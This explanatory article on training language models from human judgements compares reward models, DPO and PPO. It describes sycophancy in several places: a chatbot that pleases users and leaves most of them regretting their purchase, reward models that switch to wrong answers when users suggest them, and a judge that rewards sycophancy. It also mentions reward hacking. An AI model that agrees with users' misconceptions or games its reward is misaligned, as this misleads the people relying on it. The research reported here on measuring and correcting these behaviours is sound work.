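| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
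| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same until they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the more honest one. The main limitation is that the task had a single requirement, which was easy to check soon after the purchase. Simulating the results of medical or career advice would be much harder, and the simulator might share the judges' misconceptions.

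### What developers can correct by each route

Developers can't always improve the judgements beforehand. The routes differ in when a shared bias becomes visible and what developers can do about it.

| Route | When developers can look for the bias | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Before it trains the policy | Its scores, or the judgements it learned from |
| DPO | In the recorded comparisons, or in the finished policy | The labels, followed by retraining |
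| Imitation | In the approved outputs, or in the finished policy | The outputs, followed by retraining |
| Language-model judge | Before it trains the policy | Its written principles or rubric |
| Live human reward | After reactions have begun to change the policy | How later reactions count, or a return to an earlier version |

Developers can test a separate reward model for consistent errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models that had favoured a correct answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. The rates ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the model and the questions. The researchers then identified a direction in each model's internal representation that separated agreement from disagreement, and removed it. The rate fell in 17 of 20 tests, in one case from 37% to 16%, but rose in the other three, in one case from 76% to 89%. Developers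 therefore need to test a corrected reward model again before using it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

penalty = β × ln(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses / average of e^(r/β) over corrections)

The averages are over the starting policy's responses, and the penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the 60–40 example the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the wrong answer at its original 50%. Reducing the wrong answer's share to 10% would require a penalty of 1.5. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. The method also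 needs a detector that reliably recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

A language-model judge's written principles are easy to change, but the judge may not follow them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared responses using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, with a separate weight for each kind of behaviour. The weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that sycophancy raised a response's reward. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could refit the model with a rule that undesirable behaviours must never add to the reward. In an ordinary reward model, the problem would have been hidden in the parameters.

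Written instructions can also help an existing reward model. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Responses selected using the new scores were less sycophantic than those selected using the original scores, but much more sycophantic than those a perfect judge of truthfulness would have selected.

Developers using DPO or imitation can correct the data. If an expert rechecked a random half of the 100 votes in the example, the share favouring the wrong answer would fall from 60% to 30%. A policy trained with DPO would then give that answer 16% of the time, and one trained by imitation 30%. Refitting a reward model to the corrected votes would lead to the same 16%, so relabelling gives DPO no advantage over a reward model. DPO has the disadvantage that developers must train the policy before they can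 test what it has learned from the labels.

Live reactions leave the least time for correction, because each one changes the policy as it arrives. Developers can save reactions and check them before training, but this makes the training less immediate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, since anyone with a misconception will tend to favour answers that repeat it. With live reactions from users, the same person always does both, so checking matters more here if they are right.

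## Which route trains the better model from the same judgements?

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO and the reward-model route reach the same policy. In practice, datasets are limited and models can't represent every reward or policy, so the two routes lead to different errors.

### How much error a limited dataset leaves

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculated how far each route falls short of the best possible average reward after training on n comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of a response, and that the policy's probabilities depend in a similarly simple way on d_P features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error caused by limited data is

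- for the reward-model route: √(d_R / n)
- for DPO: d_P / (βn)

The penalty weight β appears in DPO's error because a small β turns a small mistake about the reward into a large mistake in the policy's probabilities. But a large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy even when moving further away would produce better responses. The best compromise for DPO is a β of about √(d_P/n), which gives an error of about the same size. In this theory, developers using a reward model can avoid the compromise by setting the penalty to zero, although doing so with a real language model would encourage reward hacking.

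Suppose the reward has 10 dimensions, the policy has 1,000, and developers have 10,000 comparisons. The error is then about 0.03 for the reward-model route and 0.32 for DPO with β tuned, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. DPO would need a million comparisons to reach 0.03.

This advantage comes entirely from the reward having fewer dimensions than the policy. If both had 1,000, the two errors would shrink at the same rate.

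The result can reverse if the reward model can't represent what people value. Suppose even the best reward model available is wrong by up to 0.05 on some responses. It might underrate a good response and overrate a bad one by 0.05 each, so the policy can lose up to 0.10 however many comparisons developers collect. DPO's corresponding error shrinks with β, which developers can lower as they collect more data. The table adds the reward model's 0.10 loss to the earlier calculation.

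| Comparisons | Reward model that can express the true reward | Reward model that is off by 0.05 | DPO with β tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

DPO overtakes the limited reward model at around 100,000 comparisons in this example. The exact number means little because the formulas leave out constants. DPO does better only if the policy can express the right behaviour and the reward model can't.

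### When a model is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines such limits without assuming simple rewards and policies. Its first analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so any remaining error comes from limits on what the models can express.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best behaviour? | Which route does better? |
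|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither, as both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | The reward model does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

A limited policy will inevitably make some mistakes. With a correct reward model, reinforcement learning can find the policy whose mistakes lose the least reward. DPO finds the policy that best fits the recorded judgements, which may not be the one that writes the best responses. Online DPO, which trains on new responses from the current policy, can't always match the result of reinforcement learning with a correct reward model. But if the policy and the reward model are equally limited, online DPO can do better than both standard DPO and the reward-model route.

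Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limited one, because it has a harder job. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy must choose each token by how well the response is likely to turn out. Suppose a first token can lead to two endings with rewards of 0.85 and 0, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If the reference policy writes each ending half the time, the value of that token is

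0.5 × ln(0.5 × e^(0.85/0.5) + 0.5 × e^0) = 0.59

If the reference policy writes the better ending only 10% of the time, the value falls to 0.18, although neither ending's reward has changed. The policy therefore has to learn a mixture of what people prefer and what the reference policy tends to write next.

DPO can therefore need more data than a reward model, even when both models can express the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has d features but part of the reward depends on only k of them. With n recorded pairs, a reward model trained to favour few features estimates the reward differences within those pairs with an error of at most about √(k ln d / n), whereas DPO's error is at least about d/n.

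With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 2,000 comparisons, the limits are 0.19 for the reward model and 0.5 for DPO, again ignoring constants. Above roughly 14,500 comparisons, the reward model's limit is higher than DPO's, so the formulas no longer show which is better. The proof also relies on a training method that looks for a few important features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do explicitly.

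The researchers tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last few. When only the policy was limited, the reward-model route beat online DPO, but this test used the gold reward itself as the reward model, which made it easier for that route to win. Online DPO won when only the reward model was limited. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

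Shi and colleagues use this theory to explain why early experiments disagreed. DPO could beat PPO in the paper that introduced it, but the reward model in that paper was small, also based on GPT-2-large. PPO outperformed DPO in later studies with better reward models.

### Why would a reward model help at all?

A reward model is usually built from the same network as the policy and learns from the same comparisons that direct training uses. Processing data can't add information about its source, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. A reward model can therefore only preserve or lose the information in the comparisons, and the new responses it scores add no human judgements.

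Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both routes produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the optimum. This is true for any number of comparisons, however well they cover the possible responses.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts in two ways, offline and online, using the same comparisons, starting model and DPO loss. The offline version learned from the recorded pairs. For the online version, the researchers fitted a reward model to those pairs, had the policy write 25 new summaries of each post, and trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only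 a fraction of them.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and looked for evidence against each.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| New responses are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons |
| Offline DPO doesn't stay close enough to the reference policy | The gap remained when both versions used the same penalty |
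| Extra examples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of online examples barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved a DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one model |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | They were also better on familiar responses, so the difference itself needs explaining |

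The evidence on the penalty is weak, because the same loss can restrain a policy more effectively when the training pairs resemble the policy's own outputs. Using that loss in both versions therefore doesn't make the restraint equal. The researchers acknowledge that these factors may contribute to the gap, but argue that none explains all of it.

Their own explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A rule for recognising a good summary might be short, while a rule for writing one has to specify every word. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from less data, even when they could express complicated ones. Fitting a reward model therefore finds a simple rule for what people like, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that no simple rule would explain.

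If this is right, the gap should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Another round of online training then raised the win rate by only about one point.
- They replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written one. A program that can check this must know the human-written summary, and could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

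Both results fit the explanation, but each could also have another cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so recorded comparisons cover them better, and DPO has less room to drift towards responses nobody has judged. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the human-written summary, so it may have added nothing because its scores were inaccurate, regardless of how hard the summaries were to write.

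In Razin and colleagues' route puzzle, a DPO-trained model learned to recognise correct routes without learning to write them. The difficulty of writing answers therefore can't be the only reason that implicit rewards are less accurate. It could still explain why the policies are worse, since users see what a policy writes and not how it ranks other answers.

### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran one of the most controlled tests of the full reward-model route against DPO. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and used the same preference comparisons for both methods. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8.

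| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web posts) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (language-model judgements) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (language-model judgements) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Training the same model by DPO on each of 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0.

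The difference between PPO and DPO also varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It may have done better on reasoning partly because policies trained with PPO were much more likely to work through a problem step by step. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where it reduced the starting model's safety less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average.

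A better reward model improved the trained model less than its test results suggested. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used each to choose the best of 16 responses, the gain over the starting model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But the score after PPO training rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results on grade-school mathematics.

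The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model based on the newer Llama 3. DPO raised its score from 61.3 to 64.1, and PPO raised it to 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the larger one. (The paper says at one point that DPO did better here, but it reports higher scores for PPO.) When the researchers added more mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO training, the score fell to 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3.

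### Larger gaps, and how much tuning matters

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found larger differences. It compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which trains on new responses from the policy. In the chat test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learned from HH-RLHF, and a separate reward model scored the results. In the programming tests, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model learned to solve problems from APPS and CodeContests.

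| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, average score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons of chat responses, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

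In the programming tests, PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, and iterative DPO used the same test cases to label its pairs, so the results don't compare a reward model with DPO. Both methods had nearly perfect feedback, so PPO's advantage must have come from how it used that feedback. PPO kept sampling programs from the current policy and could learn from each one without first forming pairs. However, a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer APPS problems after PPO than before it.

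On a dataset of safety comparisons, DPO's results depended heavily on how well the data suited the model. The starting model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. Xu and colleagues then finetuned the starting model on safe responses from the dataset and removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. With these changes, DPO reached 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

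PPO also needed careful tuning. With basic settings and small batches, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Larger batches, rescaled rewards and a gradually updated reference policy raised this to 44.4%. A team that used only the basic settings could therefore have concluded that iterative DPO was better. Published comparisons differ in several such choices.

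### Is it the reward model or the new responses?

PPO differs from basic DPO in both its reward model and its training data. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies online and offline with the same IPO loss to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The offline policies learned from recorded comparisons, while the online policies learned from their own new responses, ranked by a model trained on those comparisons. A separate gold model judged the results on four datasets covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness.

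Both methods improved the policies at first and then made them worse. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies were generally better, and they reached a higher peak on every dataset. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which favoured the offline policies.

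Tang and colleagues found that neither poor coverage in the recorded data nor the low quality of its responses convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training. The gap remained with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast pairs of responses. Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Using recorded responses close to what the starting policy would write did reliably improve offline training.

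This shows that the source of the responses matters, but the online policies also relied on a learned ranking model. Two earlier results help separate these effects. Fisch and colleagues' distillation used a reward model but no new responses, and with unbiased data it did only about as well as DPO. When Lin and colleagues trained a DPO policy on its own new responses, labels from an explicit reward model helped much more than labels from the policy's implicit reward.

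Swamy and colleagues also ran a test in which all the recorded summaries came from the starting model and GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair. Online training from that model did about as well as offline DPO, since it mainly replaced GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's. But a further round of online training, using summaries written by the new DPO policy, still improved the results.

These experiments suggest that a reward model helps most by judging responses that the recorded comparisons don't cover, and that new responses help much more when something can judge them well. The studies used different models and measures, so we can't combine their numbers to work out how much of the gain each factor caused. People didn't judge the new responses in any of these experiments, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain if developers used fresh human comparisons for DPO instead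 of a reward model's labels.

### How far the results apply to current models

The models in these experiments are now old. The newest in the comparisons of PPO and DPO is Llama 3, from 2024, and the 2025 studies by Swamy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues used even older and smaller models. Tang and colleagues found that larger policies didn't close the gap, which suggests it may persist, but their largest models were also far from today's.

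Chaudhry's 2026 comparison of reinforcement learning with filtered finetuning used a more recent model. But a program checked the answers, so the study doesn't show how a learned reward model would compare with DPO on human judgements.

### What developers use

In 2025, Swamy and colleagues wrote that developers of the most capable models almost always fitted a reward model and then trained the policy online. They also wrote that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 relied on reinforcement learning with the policy's own outputs. Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe more varied combinations. For coding, Cursor has used both users' reactions and rewards in simulated sessions. OneRec-V2 tested user reactions alongside a reward model for recommending videos. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 combined reinforcement learning with filtered finetuning for tasks in the physical world.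 For general chat, OpenAI used several reward signals in its GPT-4o update, while *CharacterFlywheel* kept an ordinary reward model.

These choices depend partly on the feedback available for each task. Cursor can quickly see whether users keep the model's edits. A developer of medical advice software may wait months to learn whether an answer was right, so it has more reason to pay experts for comparisons or rubrics.
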